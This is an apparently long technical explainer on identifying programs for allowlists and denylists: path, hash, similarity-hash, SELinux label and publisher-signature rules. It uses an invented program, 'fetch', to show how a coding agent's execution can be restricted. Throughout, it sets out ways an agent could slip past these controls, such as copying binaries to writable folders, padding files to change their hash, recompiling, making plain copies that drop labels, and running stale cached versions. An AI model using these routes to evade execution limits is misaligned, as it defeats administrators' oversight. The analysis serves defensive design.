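In their 2015 guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sedgewick and colleagues call a path used by itself "a very weak attribute" for an allowlist, because any malicious file that lands in an approved directory can run. But they consider the path a stronger attribute if only authorised administrators can add or change files there. They also see a practical advantage in approving a directory, because new programs and patches in it don't require a change to the list.

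They judge file names more harshly and say that nobody should use one on its own. An infected or replaced file keeps its name, and an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one. Software package names have a similar weakness, since whoever builds a package chooses its name.

A path rule therefore depends on permissions that the rule does not mention. On Linux, someone who can write to a directory can usually rename a file in it and put another in its place, even without permission to change the file's contents. The administrator has to protect both the program file and its directory, along with the settings that determine who may write to that directory. The directories above it need the same protection, because renaming one of them changes every path below it.

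A single writable subfolder is enough to undermine a broad path rule. Microsoft gives the example of a rule allowing everything on drive C, which also allows any program in a user's own folders. Even the default rule for the Windows folder needs exceptions, because ordinary users may be able to write to some of its subfolders, such as those for temporary files. AppArmor's policy development guide advises keeping the paths that assign profiles as narrow as possible and away from places where restricted programs can write. Otherwise a program could create an executable that receives a different profile from the one the administrator intended.

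Sedgewick and colleagues say that combining a path with another attribute often has significant benefits, even when permissions are strict. An AppArmor profile, for example, can require a file to have a particular extended attribute as well as a matching path. It can also restrict a rule to files that belong to the user running the program.

Write protection suits a program like `fetch`, which an administrator installs once in a system directory, but not the programs that a coding agent installs or compiles in the project's folder and then has to run. If the allowlist leaves that folder out, the agent can't test its own work. If the allowlist includes it, the agent can run anything it can write or copy there, including a copy of `fetch`.

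## How does a rule by content hash decide, and what does one changed byte do to it?

A hash rule can match a program wherever it is and whoever can write to its directory, so it works in a project folder as well as in `/usr/local/bin`. But each entry in the list covers only one exact sequence of bytes.

### From the file's bytes to a decision

Suppose the list contains the hash of the invented program `fetch`, and an agent's shell tries to run it. The kernel finds the file, and the checking software reads all 48,200 bytes and computes their hash, today usually with SHA-256. This function divides its input into 64-byte blocks and mixes each block in turn into a 256-bit internal value. The value after the last block is the hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The software looks for the hash in the list, and the kernel then runs the program or refuses it.

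Hashing a large program every time it starts would be slow, so these systems often keep the result until the file changes. *IMA Policy*, from the IMA documentation, says that IMA, the part of the Linux kernel that measures files by their hashes, does not measure an unchanged file again. This is safe only if the kernel notices every change. NetBSD, a similar operating system with its own hash checking, lets administrators mark files on untrusted storage so that it recalculates their hashes at each access.

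A small change to a file gives it an unrelated hash. The SHA-256 hash of the word `hello` begins with 2cf24dba, and that of `Hello` begins with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. On average, a change to the input flips half of the hash's 256 bits. Comparing two hashes therefore shows whether the files are identical but not how similar they are.

Finding a different file with a given hash is also practically impossible. If the function is sound, the best method is to try one file after another, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe.

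Someone who can choose both files has an easier task, because any two files with matching hashes will do. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, still far too many to be practical. If it were done, an attacker could get a harmless file approved for an allowlist and later run a harmful one with the same hash. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. Even so, fapolicyd, an allowlisting service for Linux, accepts MD5 and SHA-1 hashes from software packages unless the administrator changes a setting.

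### Which bytes count

On most systems the hash covers the whole file and nothing else. *Application control*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, lists the file's name among the things that determine the hash, but Sedgewick and colleagues make clear that it is not one of them.

Many Windows programs contain their publisher's digital signature, and renewing it changes the file without changing the program. Windows therefore uses the Authenticode hash, which omits the file's checksum and the tables that hold signature data. According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, this means administrators don't have to revise a hash rule when a publisher updates a signature. (WDAC is newer than AppLocker and is now called App Control for Business.) Changing a byte of the program's code still changes the hash, so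 the rule no longer matches the file.

If a file does not follow the Authenticode format, WDAC falls back on an ordinary hash of the whole file, but AppLocker cannot use a hash at all. Microsoft's *Error when you create an AppLocker hash rule for a file* explains that this affects some third-party installers and files with data added after signing. An administrator cannot create a hash rule for such a file, and an existing rule stops matching. In Microsoft's example, a policy allows a calculator by its hash and blocks a game by its publisher. Neither file follows the format, so both rules stopped working after a security update made Windows stricter about it. Microsoft recommends replacing such files with compliant versions, or using path rules if an administrator has to keep them.

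### Renaming, copying and padding `fetch`

The table shows how a plain SHA-256 rule for `fetch` handles the changes that the previous section applied to a path rule.

| Change | Hash of the file that runs | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename to `/usr/local/bin/get` | Same as before | Yes |
| Copy to `/home/ana/fetch` | Same for both files | Yes, for both |
| Hard link or symbolic link | Same as before | Yes |
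| A text editor replaces the file at the old path | The editor's own hash | No, and correctly |
| Padding added to the file | Unrelated to the old one | No, a missed match |
| A new release installed in place | Unrelated to the old one | No, a missed match |

Every result except the symbolic link's is the opposite of the path rule's. An ordinary copy, the easiest change for an agent to make, no longer has any effect. But changing the copy's contents requires no special privileges either, because the agent's user owns the copy.

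Padding is possible because a program file can contain bytes that the program never uses. Attackers have padded malicious programs for years. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, says that attackers can use padding to avoid hash-based blocklists. The entry lists about 30 groups and malicious programs. In one case, attackers apparently added four random letters. Others added many megabytes because some security tools cannot handle very large files.

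MITRE now says that preventive controls cannot easily stop padding, because padding relies on normal system features. MITRE previously recommended allowlisting tools such as AppLocker, since an allowlist blocks a padded file as unknown, while a denylist lets it run.

An agent can also change a program's hash without trying to evade the rule. If it downloads the source code of `fetch` and compiles it, the result will probably differ from the administrator's copy by at least a few bytes, because compilers and their settings vary. A denylist that contains only the original hash won't block the new build.

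A hash rule also cannot distinguish between two uses of the same file. BusyBox, for example, combines many utilities in one executable with one hash, so a hash rule can only permit all of them or none.

### A hash denylist built for agents

In 2026 Ona, a company that sells development environments for AI agents, introduced a hash denylist called Veto. The only source here is the company's own account, *Veto finds the executables. You just name them* (Fontana, 2026). According to that account, Veto computes a program's SHA-256 hash inside the Linux kernel and, if the hash is on the denylist, blocks the program before it starts. Renaming, copying or linking to the program does not get around the block.

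Veto's first version required the administrator to give the path of each program to block. It hashed the file at that path and then recognised copies of the file anywhere. Fontana's example is `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs JavaScript packages. Blocking `/usr/local/bin/npx` did not block the `npx` inside a container, because that was a different build with a different hash. Agents make this worse because they keep adding new executables, for example by installing a package or downloading a container image.

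Veto now accepts a bare name, such as `npx`. It searches the development environment and every container inside it for executables with that name, hashes each one and adds the hashes to the denylist. It also watches for new files, so it adds the hash of any copy that a package brings in later. Fontana stresses that Veto uses the name only to find the files and blocks them by hash.

This search catches many of the builds that a single hash would miss, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of names. Veto would also block an unrelated program called `npx`, and it would miss a new build under another name. The second problem may be rare for an agent that installs ordinary packages under their ordinary names. Fontana gives no figures for missed or false matches, or for how much the search slows a machine down. Veto was still in early access when the post appeared in April 2026.

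### Systems that combine hashes with paths or stored values

Some established systems use hashes to check that a file at a known path still has the expected contents, or that a file still matches a value stored with it. These systems can treat `fetch` quite differently from the way a plain hash rule does.

On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, fapolicyd takes its list of trusted files from the system's package database and from a file that the administrator can edit. Its integrity setting has four possible values:

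- `none`, the default, does no integrity check.
- `size` compares only the file's length with the recorded one, which is fast but misses any replacement of the same length.
- `ima` compares the length and a hash that IMA has stored with the file.
- `sha256` compares the length and calculates the hash itself.

When its `integrity` setting is `none` or `size`, fapolicyd trusts the files that a package installed regardless of their hashes. An administrator who installs fapolicyd and keeps the default setting therefore does not have a hash rule.

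Red Hat's *Enabling fapolicyd integrity checks* describes a test of the `sha256` setting. An administrator overwrites `/bin/more` with the contents of `/bin/less`, another program for viewing text. An ordinary user who tries to run `/bin/more` then gets the error "Operation not permitted". The contents of `less` are normally trusted at their own path, so a plain list of approved hashes would have let the file run. Evidently fapolicyd compares a file with the record for its path. This also stops a copy of an approved program from running at a new path, because that path has no record.

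IMA can store a known-good hash of each file in the extended attribute `security.ima`. Before the kernel uses the file, IMA recalculates the hash and refuses access if the two differ. This check is called appraisal. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* notes that it does not cover the file's name. If someone renames `mv`, which moves files, to `rm`, the name of the program that deletes them, the file still passes.

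Appraisal with a plain hash can accept a padded program. If the policy allows a file to change, IMA updates the stored hash after a program finishes writing to it. So if a process with write permission pads a program on the running system, IMA stores a new hash and the program still runs. The check does catch changes that bypass the running kernel, such as edits made to the disk from another machine. Digital signatures prevent the automatic update because the key needed to make a new signature should not be on the machine.

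IMA can also record the hashes of the files it measures in a log, which a separate computer compares with lists of approved hashes. The log includes file names, so this verifier can detect a renamed program or an outdated version that was once approved. The IMA documentation says a typical log has about 5,000 records after startup and up to 100,000 later. A record can take 300 bytes, so the log might reach 30 megabytes. The documentation advises measuring only stable, well-known files, because files that change often will have no approved hash. A program that a coding agent has just compiled won't have one either.

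Another Linux feature, fs-verity, avoids hashing a whole file before each use. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, it divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It groups these hashes into blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until one block is left. The hash of that block is the root. `fetch` has 12 blocks, the last padded with zeros. Their 12 hashes fit in one block, so that block's hash is the root. fs-verity then hashes the root together with the file's size and a few settings to get the file's digest. Changing one byte of `fetch` changes one of the 12 hashes, and therefore the root and the digest.

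The kernel can return this digest equally quickly for a file of any size. It also checks each block every time it reads that block from disk, so it detects changes made after the program has started, which a single check before the start would miss. Once fs-verity is on for a file, nobody can write to it, though people can still rename or delete it.

IPE, the Linux module for fixed-function devices, can identify programs by their fs-verity digest. An ordinary copy of a file does not include its fs-verity hash tree, so an IPE rule of this kind will not recognise a copy of `fetch`, even with identical bytes, until someone turns on fs-verity for the copy. Even then, the digests match only if both files use the same settings, because the digest includes the block size and an optional random value called a salt.

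NetBSD's Veriexec has the strictest modes of these systems. Each entry in its list contains a path, a hash and, optionally, how programs may use the file, such as running it directly or only as a script's interpreter. NetBSD's *veriexec(8)* describes four levels. Level 0 only reports problems and is the only level at which an administrator can change the list. Level 1 denies access to listed files whose hash does not match. Level 2 also forbids writing to listed files and running unlisted ones. Level 3 denies access to all unlisted files and stops anyone from creating new ones. The NetBSD guide suggests level 3 for special-purpose machines or for preserving evidence after a break-in.

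Level 2 might suit an agent that only uses installed programs. A coding agent could compile a program at that level but not test it.

The results in the next table apply when the administrator has approved `fetch`, fapolicyd's rules let only trusted files run, and IMA's policy covers both files and allows them to change.

| System and setting | Copy of `fetch` in `/home/ana` | `fetch` after padding in place |
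|---|---|---|
| Plain hash allowlist | Runs | Does not run |
| fapolicyd, `none` | Does not run | Runs |
| fapolicyd, `sha256` | Does not run | Does not run |
| IMA, stored plain hash | Runs | Runs |
| Veriexec, level 1 | Runs | Does not run |
| Veriexec, level 2 | Does not run | The kernel refuses the change |

### What updates cost

Every update changes a program's hash, whether it fixes a security hole or a spelling mistake. Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker* says that administrators must therefore update hash rules manually. Until they do, the allowlist blocks the new version. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that this can cause problematic delays for organisations that install patches quickly, especially if they do so automatically.

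Allowing an outdated version is the opposite mistake, and it is less visible. When a new version arrives, the old version's hash stays on the allowlist until someone removes it. Sedgewick and colleagues see a significant risk that vulnerable old versions will be allowed to run. Replacing the installed file does not fully solve this, because a hash rule allows a matching file wherever it is stored. An agent that finds an old copy in a backup or package cache can still run it.

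As a rough example, suppose a machine has 2,000 approved files and 5% of them change each month. The administrator has to check and add 100 new hashes a month, which takes a little over eight hours at five minutes per file. If nobody removes the old hashes, the list will contain 3,200 after a year, and 1,200 of them, more than a third, will belong to versions that updates have replaced. If one in 50 of those versions has a known security flaw, the list will include 24 flawed files.

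The list can be several times longer on Windows. The scanning tool for WDAC creates four hash rules for each file, because Windows may use any of four kinds of hash when it checks the file. If the tool can't determine whether a file runs as an ordinary program or inside the kernel, it creates eight. The 2,000 files would need between 8,000 and 16,000 rules.

A coding agent adds to this work. If it compiles 20 new executables on each of 20 working days, it produces 400 a month, four times the number of updates in the example. Most will be out of date within minutes, when the agent compiles the next version, so approving each one by hand is not realistic.

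Many allowlisting products reduce the work with what Sedgewick and colleagues call trusted updaters. The administrator chooses a service, such as the one that installs patches, and the product automatically approves every file that service adds or changes. This avoids late approvals, but the list is only as reliable as the updater. If an administrator made the agent's own compiler a trusted updater, the agent could approve whatever it compiled.

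Another way is to use hashes only where nothing else works. Microsoft describes a department whose servers run signed software from a few companies and one unsigned internal program that is rarely updated. The administrator approves the signed software by publisher and the internal program by hash, so only a new version of the internal program requires a new rule. NCSC NZ suggests starting with hashes, as the strongest kind of rule, and then deciding whether they are manageable. It considers paths and file names easier for software with monthly patches.

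### Hashes that recognise near-copies

Similarity hashes are designed to give similar files similar values, so a rule can match any file that is close enough to a known one, even if some bytes differ. Malware analysts use them to group related samples.

The best-known similarity hashing tool is ssdeep, which Jesse Kornblum published in 2006. It divides a file into pieces whose boundaries depend on the file's contents. As ssdeep moves through the file, it calculates a small value from the seven bytes it has just read and ends a piece whenever that value meets a certain condition. It then reduces each piece to one character, and the string of characters is the file's similarity hash.

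When one byte is inserted near the beginning of a file, ssdeep's later boundaries usually fall in the same places in the contents as before, so most of the string stays the same. If the pieces had a fixed length, the insertion would shift every later boundary and change every later piece. To compare two files, ssdeep counts the edits needed to turn one file's string into the other's and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the closest match. It can only compare files of broadly similar size.

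TLSH, which the security company Trend Micro published in 2013, instead counts patterns. It moves a five-byte window through the file, takes several combinations of three bytes from each position, and assigns each combination to one of 128 counters. It then records which quarter of the range from lowest to highest count each counter falls in. A few added bytes hardly affect these counts. TLSH gives a distance rather than a score, so 0 means the files are identical or nearly so, and the distance has no fixed upper limit.

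Both methods would probably recognise `fetch` after someone added a few bytes to it. They are less reliable when someone recompiles its source code with a different compiler, because that can change bytes throughout the file even though the program does the same job.

Someone also has to choose a threshold for how similar a program must be to match. A loose threshold matches more variants but also more unrelated programs, some of which share much of their code because they use the same libraries. Suppose a threshold matches 90% of the variants of `fetch` and wrongly matches one unrelated program in 1,000. On a machine with 2,000 other programs, a denylist rule would block about two harmless ones. Fifty such rules would produce about 100 wrong matches, though some might involve the same program.

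Matching files by similarity is dangerous on an allowlist. If an attacker adds a few harmful instructions to an approved program, the new file is almost identical to the original, so a similarity rule would approve it, while a rule that requires an exact hash match would block it.

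## How does a rule by security label decide, and where does the label come from?

A label rule checks only a file's security label, not its location or contents. SELinux, the main Linux system of this kind, labels processes as well as files, and each decision depends on both labels. Renaming or editing a program normally doesn't change its label, so the decision depends largely on how the file got that label.

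### From two labels to a decision

A full SELinux label, such as `system_u:object_r:fetch_exec_t:s0`, has four parts: a user, a role, a type and a level. Most decisions depend only on the type, which is why the method is called type enforcement. Red Hat's *Working With SELinux* says that users of the common "targeted" policy can generally ignore a label's user and role. The type of a running process is called its domain.

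This rule lets an agent run `fetch`:

```
allow agent_t fetch_exec_t : file execute;
```

The word `allow` grants a permission. `agent_t` is the domain of the process making the request, here an invented domain for the agent. `fetch_exec_t` is the type of the file, and `file` limits the rule to ordinary files, not directories or network sockets. The last word is the permission. A working policy would add a few related permissions, such as reading the file.

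SELinux denies access unless a rule allows it, as Red Hat explains, so an administrator who wants to stop the agent from running `fetch` leaves this line out instead of writing a rule that forbids it.

SELinux treats all files of one type alike. On Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), most ordinary programs share the type `bin_t`, so a rule about `bin_t` can't single out `fetch`. To target `fetch` alone, the administrator first has to create the type `fetch_exec_t` and assign it to the file. Red Hat's *Creating and enforcing an SELinux policy for a custom application* describes a similar procedure for a program at `/usr/local/bin/mydaemon`. The administrator loads a new policy module, which requires administrative rights, and then checks that the program runs in its own domain, `mydaemon_t`.

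### Which domain the new program enters

A child process starts in its parent's domain. When it calls execve to load a program, the kernel looks for a transition rule that fits the process's domain and the file's type:

```
type_transition agent_t fetch_exec_t : process fetch_t;
```

With this rule, a process in `agent_t` that runs a file of type `fetch_exec_t` should continue in the domain `fetch_t`. But the rule only selects the new domain and doesn't grant permission to enter it. Gentoo Wiki's *How does a process get into a certain context* lists three requirements:

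1. The old domain may execute the file.
2. The file's type is an approved entry point for the new domain.
3. The old domain may transition to the new one.

If one of these is missing, `fetch` normally doesn't start. If the policy has no transition rule for the pair, the program runs in `agent_t`, but only if the policy allows `agent_t` to run such a file without changing domain.

The second requirement protects domains that have special access. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* uses the example of `passwd`, which lets users change their passwords and so needs access to the password hashes in `/etc/shadow`. The program file has the type `passwd_exec_t`, an entry point to a domain with that access. Without the entry-point check, a process with permission to enter that domain could run any program there. The check is itself an identity rule that identifies the program by its label.

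Inheritance matters for agents because it extends a domain's limits to programs that SELinux has no specific label for. If an agent in `agent_t` writes a script, and the script starts three more programs, all of them stay in `agent_t` unless a transition rule applies.

Inheritance can also be too broad. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers research software in which a compiler has to read source files that the coding agent must not see. It describes a recent system that passes the agent's label to every process the agent starts. The compiler inherits the label, the system denies it the protected file, and the build fails. SELinux can avoid this by moving the compiler into its own domain. The paper counts kernel type enforcement among the mechanisms that can express such a rule, but notes that loading the policy requires privileges an ordinary user doesn't have. It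 also notes that none of these mechanisms stops protected material from leaving through the build's output.

Sandboxes can interfere with domain transitions. A process can set the `no_new_privs` flag, which keeps it and its descendants from gaining privileges when they run a program. Ordinary users have to set this flag before they can restrict a process with Landlock. According to *Computing Security Contexts*, part of a handbook on SELinux, a domain transition may need an extra permission when the flag is set. Under policies without that newer option, the transition can happen only if the new domain has no permissions that the old one lacks. Otherwise, `fetch` would stay in the agent's domain. A program may therefore run in its own domain when a person starts it from a terminal, but not when a sandboxed agent does.

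### Where a file's label comes from

The first labels come from paths. SELinux has a list of path patterns with a label for each. For example, an entry could assign `fetch_exec_t` to `/usr/local/bin/fetch`. The installer uses this list to label the system's files. After that, as *File System Security Contexts* explains, the labels stored with the files are authoritative. The kernel doesn't check the list when a process opens a file.

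CentOS's *Understanding the File Contexts Files* says that when several patterns match one path, the last match applies. It adds that if a file has two hard links whose paths call for different labels, the labelling program reports an error and uses the last matching entry, because the two names share one inode and so one label.

A new file normally gets its type from the directory that contains it, but a policy can change this for particular processes. *File System Security Contexts* shows the same command creating `/tmp/foo` under two policies. In one case, an unconfined process creates the file, no special rule applies, and the file takes the directory's type, `tmp_t`. In the other, a process in the domain `user_t` creates the file, and a rule for that domain and directory gives it the type `user_tmp_t`. The file's path and contents are the same in both cases.

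SELinux can also use a new file's name to choose its label. Daniel Walsh, writing for Red Hat, credits Eric Paris with adding this feature to the kernel, and it reached Red Hat's customers in RHEL 7. Before then, when an administrator created the directory `/root/.ssh`, it got the general label for the administrator's home directory, and the remote login service couldn't read the login keys inside. A policy can now give a directory called `.ssh` the right label when it is created.

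The feature also allows tighter rules. NetworkManager, which sets up network connections, has to create `resolv.conf` in `/etc`. An older policy that let it create this file also let it create any other missing file there, including the list of user accounts. A newer policy can give the special label only to a file named `resolv.conf`.

According to Red Hat's *File Name Transition*, the file name must match exactly, without wildcards, and SELinux considers only the last part of the path. The rule applies when a process creates the file and doesn't correct the labels of existing files.

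A file's name can carry information that its label lacks. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), a paper about another access-control system, reports that on Fedora 15 a new `.htaccess` file in the web server's directory got the same label as ordinary web content. The web server treats `.htaccess` as configuration, so it should be protected differently from that content. A file-name transition could give the new file its own label, but it wouldn't help if a process created the file under another name and then renamed it.

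Finally, a process can ask for a particular label when it creates a file or afterwards. According to Fedora's *How does the file context get set on a file?*, policy still has to permit the change, and a confined domain might be able to relabel files only between a couple of types. This restriction is essential because if the agent could put `fetch_exec_t` on any program, a rule that allows `fetch_exec_t` would allow every program the agent relabeled.

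Some files have no labels of their own, such as those on a memory stick whose format can't store extended attributes. An administrator can give everything on a mounted disk a single label, but SELinux then can't distinguish one program on the disk from another. Labels are also commonly lost in archives. Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* notes that `tar`, the standard archiving program, leaves them out by default, so the files an agent unpacks get the same labels as any new files in the destination directory.

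### Moving, copying and padding `fetch`

In the next table, `/usr/local/bin/fetch` has the type `fetch_exec_t`, the policy gives new files in a home directory the type `user_home_t`, and nobody asks for a special label. Files are moved only within one filesystem.

| Change | Type of the file that runs | Does a rule for `fetch_exec_t` match? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename to `/usr/local/bin/get` | `fetch_exec_t` | Yes |
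| Move to `/home/ana/fetch` | `fetch_exec_t` | Yes |
| Plain copy to `/home/ana/fetch` | `user_home_t` for the copy | Not for the copy, a missed match |
| Hard link or symbolic link | `fetch_exec_t` | Yes |
| Someone copies a text editor over the old file | `fetch_exec_t` | Yes, a false match |
| Someone moves a text editor onto the old path | The editor's own type | No, and correctly |
| Padding added to the file in place | `fetch_exec_t` | Yes |

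Moving a file within a filesystem changes its directory entry but not its inode or label. `mv` also tries to keep the label when moving a file to another filesystem, but policy may not allow it.

This behaviour regularly causes trouble for people who aren't trying to evade anything. A user writes a web page in a home directory and moves it into the web server's directory. The page keeps its `user_home_t` label, so the server can't read the page. If the user had copied the page instead, the copy would have received the right label.

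The command used to replace a program can determine which label the replacement has. In Fedora's example, copying another file over `/etc/resolv.conf` changes the contents but keeps the old label, while moving the other file to that path keeps the moved file's label. SELinux could therefore treat the resulting file differently depending on the command, even though its path and bytes would be the same in both cases.

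Padding a file in place, like copying over it, changes the bytes but keeps the inode and its label. A label rule is therefore better than a hash rule for recognising `fetch` after it has been padded. But a label rule can't detect changes to an approved program, so protection against them has to come from the rules about who may write to the file.

Whether a plain copy of a program runs under SELinux, and within what limits, depends on the loaded policy. The copy's label depends on the domain of the process that makes it and the type of the destination directory. If the agent is unconfined, the copy in `/home/ana` runs without the limits of `fetch_t`. If the agent runs in `agent_t` and that domain may execute `user_home_t` files, the copy runs within the limits of `agent_t`. If `agent_t` may not execute them, the copy doesn't run, even though its bytes are identical to those of a program the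 policy allows.

A user can tell `cp` to preserve the original label, though Red Hat warns that policy may prevent this too. An agent trying to avoid a restriction on `fetch_exec_t` would use a plain copy, which `cp` makes by default.

A rule that still matches a program after a rename may later stop matching it. As a routine repair, an administrator can run `restorecon`, which resets file labels according to a list of path patterns. Suppose the list has an entry for `/usr/local/bin/fetch` but none for `/usr/local/bin/get`. After `fetch` is renamed to `get`, the program keeps the label `fetch_exec_t` until someone runs `restorecon` on the directory. It then gets the ordinary label for programs stored there, and the rule no longer matches it.

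### Is a label just a stored path?

Andreas Gruenbacher, one of AppArmor's developers, and Stephen Smalley of the US National Security Agency argued about how files get their labels on the Linux kernel mailing list in June 2007. Gruenbacher wrote on 4 June that SELinux turns paths into labels when it first labels a system, while AppArmor in effect works out a file's label each time a process opens the file. A renamed file therefore keeps its SELinux label, but AppArmor works out its label from the new name.

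Smalley objected two days later that SELinux's kernel code never bases a decision on a path. He added that names are "far less tranquil than labels", meaning they change more often while the system is running.

In the thread *AppArmor*, Gruenbacher (2007) accepted the point about the kernel. But a trusted program had created the labels from paths, and Gruenbacher called this initial labelling an essential part of the SELinux model. Leaving aside new and relabelled files, one could say that SELinux decides by the paths files had when they got their labels.

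Smalley and Gruenbacher are both right, but about different moments. When an agent runs `fetch`, the kernel checks the label `fetch_exec_t` regardless of where the file is, as Smalley said. But `fetch` has that label because its path matched a pattern, so a mistake in the pattern carries over into every later decision. Gruenbacher's exception for new files is a large one for coding agents, which constantly create programs. Those programs get their labels mainly from the agent's domain and the directory. Since file-name transitions were added, the kernel may also use the last part of the name, but only to choose a label, not to decide access.

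Smalley's claim about stability depends on who can rename and relabel files. Anyone who can write to a directory can generally rename the files in it, but the policy must separately permit relabelling. This is an advantage when the agent is confined. An ordinary unconfined user can often relabel files too, as Red Hat's examples show, and then labels are not much harder to change than names. A stable label on the original file also has no effect on a copy.

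In a reply on 11 June, Smalley (2007, *AppArmor*) gave another reason for wanting stability. If names or labels can change at any time, an administrator can't work out what the policy permits without considering when each change happens. Paths are also ambiguous, since `/a/b/c` may refer to different files in two AppArmor profiles, or to the same file as `/d/e/f`. Smalley concluded that nobody can combine the profiles into a statement about the whole system.

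Gruenbacher had answered part of this in advance. AppArmor's rules also sort files into groups that get the same treatment, but the groups are implicit in the rules as a whole, whereas SELinux names each group with a label. That description is fair, but Smalley's difficulty remains. An SELinux administrator can work out from the policy which domains may execute files labelled `fetch_exec_t`. To answer the same question about a file under AppArmor, an administrator also needs to know the file's hard links and the mounts that each process sees. However, the SELinux answer covers only files with that label, and not an identical program labelled `user_home_t`.

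Gruenbacher also argued that the two models "cannot be modeled in terms of each other". Renaming a file shows this when the labels are fixed. If `fetch` becomes `get`, a path rule for the old name no longer applies, but a label rule still does. To imitate AppArmor, a label-based system would have to relabel the file after every rename. In the same thread, Cowan (2007), in *AppArmor*, reported that AppArmor's developers had tried a label-based version without success. One problem was that renaming a directory near the top of a large tree could require relabelling everything below it instantly.

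In a later message in the *AppArmor* thread, Smalley suggested using a background service to relabel files when their names changed. Smalley thought a short delay would matter little, because a system based on names already lets them change at any time. To protect a new file during the delay, the policy could give it the most restrictive label first and let the service relax that label later. But Smalley considered the same service a bad foundation for SELinux itself.

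By then the two were closer to agreement than in their opening messages. Gruenbacher said that labels are useful for verifying a security model and following the flow of information. Smalley agreed that SELinux shouldn't try to copy AppArmor exactly and asked whether it could meet the same practical needs in another way. Smalley mentioned using the last part of a new file's name as one possibility, and the kernel later gained that feature. But Smalley still held that "access rights shouldn't change automatically when a file is renamed", any more than the file's owner should.

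Smalley also pointed out that, contrary to a common impression, changing an SELinux policy doesn't always require relabelling files. To let another domain run `fetch`, an administrator only has to add an `allow` rule. Relabelling is necessary when the administrator wants to treat two files of the same type differently.

### Which system a machine uses, and whether it confines the agent

The choice between paths and labels usually comes with the Linux distribution. RHEL, CentOS and Fedora come with SELinux, which uses labels, while Ubuntu and Debian come with AppArmor, which uses paths. Tumbleweed, openSUSE's rolling distribution, switched its default from AppArmor to SELinux in February 2025. *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default* (DeMaio, 2025) reports that new installations now enforce SELinux unless the user chooses AppArmor in the installer. Existing installations did not change, so two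 up-to-date Tumbleweed machines may apply different kinds of rule to the same agent.

SELinux covers more of the kernel than AppArmor. AppArmor's own comparison lists 217 hooks for SELinux and 80 for AppArmor in Linux 6.19, and says that AppArmor's developers are working to narrow the gap. It also warns that the count can mislead, because AppArmor can be finer-grained in some situations. The difference matters little for recognising programs, since both systems check execve, but it matters more for controlling what a program may do once it is running.

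Default policies affect agents more than the number of hooks does. Red Hat's *Managing confined and unconfined users* says that RHEL by default maps all users, including administrators, to the SELinux user `unconfined_u`. Their processes normally run in the domain `unconfined_t`, where, according to Red Hat's *Confining Users*, they can do what standard Linux permissions allow. openSUSE's *SELinux Userspace Utilities* (2026) describes the same default on Fedora and openSUSE and explains it as a balance between security and usability, in which the policy concentrates on well-known system services.

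A coding agent that Ana starts from a terminal on such a machine inherits `unconfined_t`. The machine's settings may show SELinux in enforcing mode, but it places few limits on the agent. The main exception is a program with a transition rule. If the policy moves `fetch` from `unconfined_t` to `fetch_t`, the agent's download runs within the limits of `fetch_t`. A plain copy of `fetch` in Ana's home directory has the wrong type for that transition and runs unconfined.

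The difference between Red Hat's default and AppArmor's profiles is smaller than AppArmor's comparison makes it look. The profiles apply whoever the user is, but SELinux also confines a program that has its own domain, even when an unconfined user starts it. And AppArmor places no limits on an agent that has no profile and hasn't inherited one.

An agent may start out more strictly confined in a container than in a terminal, but moving it into a container doesn't guarantee that it enters a confined domain. Red Hat (2026) lists SELinux among the protections for agents on OpenShift, its platform for running containers. But according to AppArmor's comparison, Docker on Red Hat systems leaves its SELinux confinement off unless an administrator enables it.

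On an ordinary machine, an administrator can give the agent a separate account and map it to a confined SELinux user. An account mapped to `user_u` can't use `su` or `sudo` to become the administrator, but it can use the network and, by default, run programs from its home directory and `/tmp`, so a copy of `fetch` would still work there. An account mapped to `guest_u` can also run the copy by default, but it has no network access, so the download fails whatever label the program has. The administrator can also turn off the `guest_exec_content` setting to stop `guest_u` accounts from running programs in directories they can write to, including the copy and anything the agent has just compiled.

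## Can a rule rely on who signed or installed the program?

A hash rule for the invented program `fetch` needs a new entry after every update. An administrator who trusts the company that makes `fetch`, or the service that installs it, can base the rule on the company's signature or the installing service instead. The rule then covers future releases, but it also covers everything else the company signs or the service installs.

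### How a signature identifies a publisher

Suppose a company called Brightwell publishes `fetch.exe` for Windows. Brightwell has a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. A certificate authority, which checks publishers' identities, gives Brightwell a certificate that ties the public key to the company's name. For each release, Brightwell calculates the file's hash, signs the hash with the secret key, and attaches the signature and certificate to the file.

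When an agent starts `fetch.exe` on a machine with a publisher rule, the check goes roughly like this:

1. Windows calculates the file's hash.
2. It uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash. If someone has changed the program since Brightwell signed it, the check fails.
3. It follows the chain of certificates upward. The authority signed Brightwell's certificate, a higher authority may have signed that authority's own, and the chain has to end at a root certificate that the machine already trusts.
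4. It checks that the certificate was valid when Brightwell signed the file.
5. It compares the publisher in the certificate with the one in the rule.

Two companies can have the same name, so a name alone doesn't reliably identify a publisher. According to Microsoft, a publisher rule in App Control (formerly WDAC) therefore combines the company's name with a certificate further up the chain, usually the one just below the root.

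Renaming or copying `fetch.exe` doesn't affect the rule, because the signature is inside the file. Padding the file changes its hash, so the signature no longer matches and Windows can't confirm that the file came from Brightwell. An allowlist then blocks the padded copy, but a denylist lets it run. The same happens with a copy of `fetch` that the agent compiles from source, because it has no Brightwell signature.

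Sedgewick and colleagues see easier maintenance as the main benefit, because the list needs changing only when the organisation adopts a new publisher or a publisher changes its signing key. The main obstacle in 2015 was that many publishers didn't sign their files. An organisation can sign its internal programs with its own key. It can also add its signature to a vendor's program, so that a rule requires both the vendor's signature and the organisation's approval.

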